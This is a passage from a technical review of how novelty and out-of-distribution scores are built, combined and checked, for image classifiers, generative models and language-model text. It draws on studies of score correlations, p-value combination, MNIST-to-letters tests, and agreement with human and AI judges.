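In the plane, the classifier uses x and ignores y, while D_r measures only y. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, build a detector by making a similar split inside an image classifier. Let z be an image's features and w the weights that the classifier uses for the class it has chosen. They divide z into two parts:

z∥ = (z·w / ‖w‖²) w

z⊥ = z − z∥

The first part, z∥, determines the logit of the chosen class. The other part, z⊥, doesn't affect that logit, but it tends to point in a similar direction for all real members of the class. One score measures the classifier's confidence, and the other measures how closely z⊥ matches the usual direction for the class.

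These two scores had a correlation of 0.30 in one test and 0.40 in another. An earlier method, NNGuide, combines confidence with neighbour distance in the full feature space, and its two parts had a correlation of 0.75 in the first test.

Yang and colleagues argue that the scores' failures are approximately independent because the two parts are perpendicular. This is too strong, because novel outputs may tend to depart in both directions at once. In the plane, x and y are also perpendicular, but D_r and entropy would always agree on the ranking if a model produced only outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and always disagree if it produced only outputs at (0, 0) and (2, 2). The scores can disagree because the directions are separate, but how often they do depends on the model's outputs.

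Some outputs, like (0, 0), are unusual mainly because they lie between two known classes. Sasli and colleagues looked at the 10% of ordinary test spectra on which their classifier was least confident. Of these, 72% had an anomaly score below the 95th percentile for ordinary spectra, so most were hard to label but did not look unfamiliar. Confidence also predicted the classifier's mistakes better than the anomaly score did, with an AUROC of 0.895 compared with 0.830.

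In the jamming data, among traffic that a first filter had marked as suspicious, the classifier was less confident about ordinary traffic than about unseen attacks, which is the wrong order for detecting novelty. Median energy, which is higher when confidence is lower, was −3.17 for known attacks, −2.88 for unseen attacks and −2.12 for ordinary traffic. The reconstruction signal was close to zero for ordinary traffic and had a median of 4.57 for unseen attacks, which would help to explain its negative correlation with energy.

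### Averages and single outputs

Two scores can both be higher on average for novel outputs and still disagree about which outputs are the most novel. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1 within the ordinary group and within the novel group, and both average 2 points higher in the novel group. Suppose also that within each group the scores are unrelated. If a share p of all outputs is novel, the correlation over all outputs is

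r = 4p(1 − p) / (1 + 4p(1 − p))

The correlation between the scores is 0.5 when half of the outputs are novel and about 0.04 when one in a hundred is. In both cases, both scores are higher on average for novel outputs, but within the novel group they are uncorrelated.

Similarly, for the jamming signals, the correlation between reconstruction and feature distance was 0.27 over all the traffic but only 0.04 among unseen attacks, so most of the overall correlation probably came from differences between types of traffic. The two scores could help to tell unseen attacks from ordinary traffic, but their rankings of the unseen attacks were almost unrelated.

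For someone choosing designs from a model's output, it matters more that the scores agree on novel outputs than on ordinary ones. Anyone computing the rank correlations that Das and colleagues left out should therefore separate the outputs that people judged novel from those they judged ordinary.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Before scores are combined, a higher value has to mean "more novel" for all of them. The one-class margin only needs its sign reversed, but the right direction for a score isn't always known in advance. In *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus*, Risca, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors on electrical readings from an industrial loom. The detectors' AUROCs were 0.977, 0.458, 0.116 and 0.076, so reversing the scores of the last three would have improved their AUROCs.

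An AUROC of 0.076 means the detector usually scored faults lower than normal readings. Reversing the sign of the scores would have raised the AUROC to 0.924, but nobody could have known to do that without labelled faults. Classifier entropy has the same problem, because its direction differed between the digits and the fashion images.

The simplest common scale is the z-score:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

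where the mean and standard deviation come from ordinary items. Shin and Kim, Yang and colleagues, and Risca and colleagues all use it. It leaves each score's own ranking unchanged. However, a score with no upper limit can dominate the total. A very distant output could rank first on kNS alone, for example, because entropy has a maximum and kNS does not.

Another option is to convert each score to a p-value, the share of ordinary items that look at least as novel. Sasli and colleagues use the version

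p = (number of ordinary items scoring at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of ordinary items. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) recommends p-values because they deal with differences in both scale and direction. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses p-values of this kind to guarantee a limit on the rate of false alarms.

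However, p cannot fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of ordinary items. With 999 ordinary items, every output more extreme than all of them gets 0.001, so p-values can't rank the most unusual outputs. They are better for filtering outputs than for finding the most novel design.

Under either method, the ordinary items should not come from the training set. A training example has a kNS of zero if the search counts it as its own neighbour, and an autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones. Using training examples as the standard would make ordinary new outputs look novel.

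Fisher's method is a common way to combine p-values. *CODiT* (2022) gives the formula for n p-values with product t:

combined p = t × Σ (−ln t)ⁱ / i!, for i from 0 to n − 1

Two p-values of 0.05 have a product of 0.0025 and a combined p-value of 0.0175, so two moderately unusual scores are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

But the formula assumes that the p-values are independent. If four scores are identical and each gives a p-value of 0.05, the formula returns 0.0023, even though three of them add no evidence. A threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary outputs would then flag about 14%. The groups of highly correlated astronomical scores are close to this case.

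*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* also considers the harmonic mean of the p-values, which usually works best when the scores are not independent. For four identical p-values of 0.05, the harmonic mean is still 0.05. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists Bonferroni's method among the alternatives. This method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of scores, which is safe but would give 0.2 in the same example.

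Some methods multiply scores. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) converts a detector's score into the share of ordinary inputs with scores at least as extreme, then multiplies that share by a score for how well the input's content fits a set of logical rules. The two scores come from very different sources, so they are less likely to contain the same information.

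### When combining scores helps

If k standardised scores all have a correlation of r with one another, their average has a variance of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Averaging k unrelated scores (r = 0) reduces the variance to 1/k of a single score's, because their random errors tend to cancel. If the scores are near-copies of each other, r is close to 1 and averaging hardly changes the variance.

The table shows how this affects detection. It assumes that every score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both novel and non-novel outputs, and that a useful score averages 1 point higher for the novel ones. The correlations are within each group.

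| Combination | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One useful score | 0.76 |
| Average of four useful scores, correlation 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Average of four useful scores, correlation 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Average of four useful scores, correlation 0 | 0.92 |
| Average of one useful and one useless score, correlation 0 | 0.69 |

*Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection* (2016) adds that combining detectors reduces variance but has not been shown to reduce bias, the error that remains no matter how many detectors are averaged. For example, if every score is computed from the same latent codes, averaging the scores cannot detect a feature that the encoder discarded.

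A low correlation between two scores is not enough reason to use both, because a useless score also has a low correlation with a good one. Yang and colleagues found an example in ComboOOD, a method that adds Mahalanobis distance to neighbour distance. In one test, the correlation between the two distances was −0.06, but only because Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50).

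Sasli and colleagues' results show both effects. They averaged the ranks from all 16 scores, giving more weight to those with higher AUROCs, and got an AUROC of 0.853, lower than the 0.882 of the best single score. The drop more likely came from including weaker scores, such as the four uncertainty scores, whose AUROCs were between 0.68 and 0.72, than from the redundancy within families that they blame. Redundancy alone would leave an average about as good as its members.

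Logistic regression on three of the least correlated scores did much better, at 0.939. With all 16 scores, the same method reached 0.938 according to the appendix but 0.976 according to the main text, so it is unclear whether the other 13 scores helped.

The jamming detector gained most from a signal that was both different and strong. The table shows the share of unseen attacks that each combination flagged.

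| Signals | Unseen attacks flagged |
|---|---|
| Energy | 8.4% |
| Feature distance | 57.2% |
| Energy and feature distance | 57.8% |
| Reconstruction | 94.1% |
| All three | 97.1% |

Adding energy to feature distance gained only 0.6 points. Using all three signals gained 3 points over reconstruction alone and reduced the share of known attacks mistaken for new ones from 9.2% to 6.6%. Bouferroum and colleagues tried 66 sets of weights, and equal weights detected the most unseen attacks at the threshold they used for this test. The best 15 sets were within 1 point of one another, so the exact weights mattered little.

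Combining two different inputs doesn't always improve detection. Johnston and colleagues combined activations with estimates of each part's effect on the answer and found no improvement, even though the correlation between the two kinds of detector was only 0.60.

Strongly correlated scores can still be worth combining if one adds information about the difficult cases. Shin and Kim designed a score for near images that measures how unusual an image is within its predicted class, using only the 16 feature directions most active for that class. They added it to each existing detector at half weight. This raised the AUROC on near images for all 18 detectors on all seven networks, even though the new score's rank correlation with the existing scores was as high as 0.83. On one network, the average gain was 4.8 points, compared with 1.9 for adding another existing detector.

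The new score was weak on textures, with an AUROC of about 0.74 to 0.78 on two of the networks. On those networks, it made 9 of the 18 detectors worse at recognising textures, by up to 1.75 points. A score that helps detect one kind of novelty can therefore make another kind harder to detect, as the last row of the AUROC table suggests.

### Sums, maximums and learned combinations

Summing the scores lets a very ordinary value on one score cancel an unusual value on another. Taking the most novel-looking value avoids this, but one faulty score can then raise many false alarms. *DCSO* (2019) similarly says that averaging can lose the best detectors along with the worst, while taking the maximum is riskier but can gain more.

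Yang and colleagues compared three rules for combining their two scores and averaged the results over five pairs of network and dataset. Adding the scores gave an AUROC of 0.849. A soft version of "flag the image if either score is unusual" gave 0.838, and "flag it only if both are unusual" gave 0.827. All three rules did better than either score alone (0.806 for confidence and 0.813 for the other score).

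With labelled anomalies, a model can learn to combine the scores. Sasli and colleagues used a set of decision trees, which can respond to patterns such as a moderate distance together with high confidence. The trees caught 99 of the 289 unfamiliar spectra with 1% false alarms, compared with 86 for the best single family. Between them, the four families caught 106, but their separate thresholds could allow up to 4% false alarms.

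The full system caught 238 spectra, including 54 of the 67 novae. The researchers credit much of this to combining families, but they had also used other labelled anomalies to retrain the network that produces the 192 numbers. The sample for each round was balanced by type, so it probably included other novae. Retraining raised the number of spectra caught from 99 to 238, and the researchers report that novae were among the kinds that gained most. Someone looking for a design that nobody has seen would have no such examples to train on.

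Even without labels, one can choose how many scores must agree to flag an output. In the plane, flagging outputs that look unusual on at least one score would find all four departures, while requiring all four scores to agree would find only (0, 2). For the spectra, the first rule found 106 of the 289 unfamiliar objects and the second found 7.

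## Do the scores match what people call novel?

Novelty scores only partly match what people call novel. They often agree, with people and with one another, about which models or methods produce more novel outputs, but they agree much less about which of several similar outputs is the most novel. Both checks on the scores, held-out classes and human judgement, have faults too, so a mismatch does not always mean that the score is wrong.

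### Two yardsticks

Holding out a class gives a test with known answers. For example, one can train a model on digits and treat letters as the novel kind. The test takes little effort to run or repeat, since nobody has to judge each image. It assumes that every letter is novel and no digit is, although an O looks like a 0. It also assumes that a model or score that does well on letters will do well on whatever new kinds people want later.

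People can also judge the novelty of symbols that belong to no existing class, but relying on their judgement means assuming that they know what the training data look like. That is reasonable for ten digits. Nobody has read the trillions of words used to train a language model, so readers who call a phrase novel mean that it is new to them. Cintas and colleagues add that people cannot label very large datasets, get tired, and vary in their judgements.

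### Letters as a stand-in for novelty

Cherti, Kégl and Kazakçı used held-out classes in *Out-of-Class Novelty Generation*. They trained nearly 1,000 autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) on MNIST digits and generated 1,000 images with each. To find letters among the images, they trained a classifier on the ten digits and 26 letters from computer fonts. They included the digits because a classifier trained only on letters would have labelled many 6s as b.

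They used this classifier to define two measures:

out-of-class count = ½ × (share of images classified as a letter with over 95% probability) + ½ × diversity

out-of-class max = ½ × (average probability of each image's most likely letter) + ½ × diversity

Diversity is the entropy of the images' most likely letters, divided by its maximum, log 26. It is 0 if every image most resembles the same letter and 1 if all 26 letters come up equally often. A model that drew a perfect A a thousand times would get the highest count without this term, but it gets 0.5 with it. Noise can also get 0.5 under the published formula, if its most likely letters happen to be spread evenly over the alphabet.

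The researchers compared these measures with three others. Letter objectness is the Inception Score computed with a letter classifier. Letter Parzen fits a smooth density to a model's outputs and measures how probable real letters are under it, and digit Parzen does the same for real digits. For each measure, they took the ten best autoencoders and the ten best GANs and labelled each model by eye, according to what its images mostly showed. The label "bad" means noise or shapes that aren't symbols.

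| Measure used to pick the top 20 | Letters | Digits | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class max | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Out-of-class count | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Letter objectness | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Letter Parzen | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Digit Parzen | 0 | 17 | 3 |

Out-of-class count and max never picked a digit generator, but a quarter or more of their picks were bad. Letter objectness picked only one bad model, but half of its picks drew digits. Letter Parzen mostly picked digit generators even though it tests for letters. The researchers suggest that clean digits are closer to letters, pixel by pixel, than the letter generators' rougher symbols are. They recommend using letter objectness to find models that draw cleanly, and count and max to find those that draw letters.

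The comparison favoured count and max. For each model, the labellers saw up to 390 images, the fifteen that the combined classifier rated most likely to be each letter. Count and max use the same classifier, so these were the images that raised those two scores the most.

The rank correlations between the measures were close to zero. Count and max had a correlation of −0.03 with each other. With letter objectness, count had a correlation of −0.13 and max had one of −0.07. The highest correlation among the four letter measures was 0.21, between objectness and Parzen. Correlations between letter measures and digit measures ranged from −0.20 to 0.08.

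These figures probably understate how well the measures agree overall, because the researchers used only the top 10% of models on each score. If two scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.23 among models in the top 10% on one score. The measures may therefore agree on which models are poor but rank the best ones differently.

### Does the test reward only known novelty?

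Most images from the letter-drawing models were neither digits nor letters. Neither a smudge nor a well-formed symbol that resembles no letter adds to the first term of the out-of-class count. The test therefore seems to reward only novelty the experimenter already knew about, which is a serious objection if the aim is to find something nobody has seen.

Cherti and colleagues reply that letters are only a sample of the possible symbols other than digits. A model that draws recognisable letters without having seen any can produce meaningful symbols of new kinds, and some of its other symbols may be the start of new categories. Such models are not typical. When the researchers selected models for generating good digits, they got models that had memorised the ten digit types.

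This reply is convincing for a model chosen without reference to letters, but weaker for the best 20 of 1,000 models, because they were selected using letters. A fairer test would select models on letters and then check them on symbols not used in the selection, such as Greek letters or musical notation.

A score such as reconstruction distance doesn't use letters, so a good result isn't circular. But the result may not carry over to other kinds of novelty, as Li and colleagues found when they moved from new kinds of object to textures.

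### Creative groups and creative images

Cintas and colleagues used the human labels from Das and colleagues instead. Their scan of the generating network gives each image a p-value at each unit, the share of ordinary images that activated the unit at least as strongly. It then looks for the group of images and units with the largest excess of low p-values, scored as

F = N × [a ln(a/α) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − α))]

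where N is the number of p-values in the group, α is a threshold such as 0.05, and a is the share of p-values below it. If 20 of an image's 100 p-values are below 0.05, when chance would produce 5, F is about 14. Ten images with the same excess give 140. Weak signs of novelty therefore add up over a group, although the search will find some excess even among ordinary images.

As with the digits, groups containing creative images were easy to detect, but single creative images were not. For fashion items, the AUROC was 0.990 for groups in which half the images were creative and 0.596 for single images. For paintings by ArtGAN, it was 0.913 for groups and 0.528 for single images. The paintings had no human labels, so "creative" there probably means only that the modified network made them.

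The researchers showed ten volunteers three sets of eleven paintings. Each set contained an ordinary ArtGAN output and paintings that the scan had selected, and the volunteers said whether each selected painting was creative compared with the ordinary one. On average, more than five of the ten volunteers called 78% of the paintings creative. They said the creative paintings changed one property, such as the colours or the structure, and described the others as blurred, shapeless or too close to the original.

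This is weak evidence that the scan finds creative images. With about 30 images, sampling error alone is roughly 15 percentage points either way. More importantly, the researchers report no comparable figure for images the scan did not select. Comparing each image with an ordinary one may also have encouraged people to call any visible change creative.

### Scores for text

Researchers who study language models use similar scores, and have tested them against people more often:

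- Embedding distance resembles nearest-neighbour distance. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, that reflects its meaning, and the score is the distance to other texts' embeddings.
- N-gram novelty depends on unseen word sequences, and a common version, the Creativity Index, averages over several sequence lengths.
- Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds each word, on average. Like likelihood, it comes from the probabilities that a model assigns.

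Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, built a version of embedding distance that covers a model's whole pretraining collection. They define the novelty of an output y as

min over d of (1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d)))

where d is a training passage, φ gives the embedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. In practice, they retrieve the 100 closest passages, compare them with the output in more detail, and divide the highest similarity by the median for human writing that isn't in the collection. A result of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as fresh human text is, and a lower result means that it is more novel. The division plays the same role as the one in kNS, but uses human writing as the standard instead of the local spacing of the data.

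A stock phrase can score as novel if the reference data leaves out the training data it came from. When the researchers asked a fine-tuned model how many people were in its family, it replied that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. The reply scored 0.52, much more novel than the human-written reference answers, because the model had learned this phrasing from later training data that the score does not cover.

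### Agreement with readers

Davydov and colleagues checked their score on 149 questions that a base model and its fine-tuned version had both answered correctly. One person saw each pair of answers in random order and chose the more novel or creative one. The choice matched the score for 124 pairs (83%).

This result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the researchers chose two models that their score already separated widely. Answer length may also have contributed to the agreement. In one published example, the basic model's answer is only that swallowing gum is harmless, while the fine-tuned model's answer includes a warning about a blockage and some advice. A reader who always preferred the fuller answer might have agreed with the score nearly as often. The researchers warn that distance from the training data is not the same as a reader's sense of novelty, and that the two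 may not agree elsewhere.

Nonsense is another difficulty, because it is also far from the training data. This test excluded it by keeping only correct answers. In a separate sample of 50 unprompted texts from each of four models, the researchers judged between 0 and 8 of each model's texts incoherent. Removing those texts did not change how the models compared.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* reports a larger and harder test, in which 26 professional writers rated phrases in passages from New Yorker stories and in AI-written versions of the same material. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found it novel and it made sense both on its own and in context. Each standard deviation increase in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a phrase was creative. Of the most n-gram-novel phrases, 91% were not creative, but novel phrases were rare overall, with the writers calling only 7% of all phrases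 novel. Choosing phrases by n-gram novelty makes finding a creative one only slightly more likely.

N-gram novelty also missed creative phrases made of ordinary words, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here". About a quarter of the creative phrases scored below average. GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" used rare wording but didn't fit its context. For one of the open models, the odds that a phrase fitted its context fell by about 38% with each standard-deviation increase in n-gram novelty, but for human writing they didn't change. A high score is therefore less likely to indicate good writing when a model wrote the text.

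Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared several metrics on three kinds of text. They treated film plots by people, unconventional solutions to practical problems, and accepted research papers as creative. They treated film plots by AI, conventional solutions, and rejected papers with soundness and presentation ratings similar to those of the accepted papers as uncreative. Each cell below gives the average for the supposedly creative texts first. A higher score should mean a more creative text.

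| Texts | Creativity Index | Perplexity | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Problem solutions | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Research papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index separated the plots clearly but did not separate the solutions or papers. Perplexity carried almost no information. It was slightly higher for the AI plots, which Lu and colleagues cite as a contradiction between the metrics, but the difference is well within sampling error. A measure of stock sentence patterns gave a clearer contradiction. These patterns were rarer in human plots and accepted papers, as expected, but more common in unconventional solutions.

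The success on plots is also hard to interpret. The labels record who wrote each plot, so a metric could do well by detecting AI writing without measuring creativity.

### Do readers agree with one another?

A score cannot match readers' judgments well if the readers disagree with each other. Lu and colleagues showed annotators 30 pairs of texts from each dataset, and the annotators picked the supposedly creative text 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

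*Death of the Novel(ty)* reports an agreement of 0.78 on novelty among the professional writers, only slightly above the 0.74 or so expected if each had marked 7% of phrases as novel at random. The statistic is a version of kappa that assumes two people would agree half the time by chance. The researchers chose it because ordinary kappa can be misleading when one label is rare. But with random marking at that rate, any two writers would agree on about 87% of phrases, mostly that they weren't novel.

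Of the 2,783 phrases, 589 (21%) received at least one "novel" label, compared with about 20% if the writers had marked phrases independently. This is further evidence that the writers had quite different ideas about which phrases were novel. A score could still predict how an average reader would respond, but no score could match every writer's labels.

AI judges seem more consistent. In *One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), five AI models rated the novelty of 950 responses from 1 to 5. Two judges ranked a pair of responses to the same prompt in opposite orders only 1.5% to 6.1% of the time, though many comparisons were ties. The judges had an easier task than the writers because they saw ordinary responses to compare against. The researchers acknowledge that the judges' agreement doesn't show that people would share their view.

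AI judges can also be sensitive to wording. In Lu and colleagues' tests, changing "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question produced contradictory verdicts on about a fifth of the solutions. Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may be more consistent.

### New wording or new content?

*GENIE* (2026) tests what text metrics respond to. The researchers took 100 AI-written stories and had a language model rewrite each one, changing one feature at a time, such as the plot, setting or narrator's perspective. They also made paraphrases, which changed only the wording. A metric for novel content should respond to the rewrites but not to the paraphrases.

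Their own metric, also called GENIE, compares stories by their answers to the same set of questions, such as where the story takes place. The novelty of a story's setting is the average difference between its answers to the setting questions and those from a reference collection of stories.

The table gives the effect of some of the changes as the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of those score changes. NoveltyBench groups responses by whether they offer a reader something different, and LitBench predicts which story people would prefer.

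| Change | GENIE | Embedding distance | Creativity Index | NoveltyBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.01 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.14 | −0.87 |
| Plot | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.30 | −0.33 |
| Setting | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.44 | −0.48 |
| Style | 0.38 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.07 | −1.53 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.03 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 0.69 | −0.94 |

The Creativity Index responded strongly to every kind of change, including paraphrases. On its own scale, a paraphrase raised it by 0.12 on average and a new plot by only 0.09. Embedding distance changed little when the researchers paraphrased a story or when they replaced its plot (about 0.01 for a new plot), so someone using it to find original plots could easily miss them. LitBench scores fell after every change, probably because the rewrites were often forced, as in a story told by a group of canned goods.

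GENIE did best, but the test favoured it because the researchers changed the same features that it measures. When they checked 270 pairs, they judged that only 22% of the plot rewrites had left the other features largely unchanged. They also did not ask readers whether the rewritten stories seemed more novel, so the test shows what each metric detects but not which one would match people's judgements of novelty.

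### Many prompts or one

Chen and colleagues measured how closely three types of novelty metric agree on 58,090 responses from three language models, using four sets of prompts and five sampling methods. Each metric compared a response with ten ordinary responses by the same model to the same prompt. The three types were an AI judge's rating, the embedding distance to the nearest ordinary response, and n-gram novelty.

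The table gives the rank correlations. The first column compares averages for 60 combinations of model, prompt set and sampling method. The last column compares only the ten responses that one method gave to one prompt.

| Metrics | Averages | All responses | Same prompt and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and embedding distance | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Judge and n-gram novelty | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
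| Embedding distance and n-gram novelty | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

The metrics largely agreed on which methods and prompts led to novel responses, but not on which of ten responses to one prompt was the most novel. Some of the agreement in the middle column comes from the study's design, because one of the five sampling methods supplied the ordinary responses used for comparison. Its outputs therefore got nearly the lowest possible novelty on every metric. Excluding them lowers the correlation between the judge and embedding distance from 0.79 to 0.70.

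Chen and colleagues argue that measurement noise cannot explain the disagreement, because each metric's averages were nearly the same across random halves of the prompts. This is good evidence that the averages are reliable, but weak evidence about single responses, where a judge's rating may vary between runs. However, embedding distance and n-gram novelty don't use a judge, and their correlation was still only 0.37. N-gram novelty was also near its maximum for responses that the judge rated only 2 or 3 out of 5, so it could hardly distinguish them from more novel ones.

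The drop in correlation from 0.79 to 0.38 matters most to someone who generates several stories from one prompt and wants the most original. If the scores follow bell curves, two metrics with a correlation of 0.79 rank a random pair of responses in the same order about 80% of the time. At 0.38, they agree about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated metrics.
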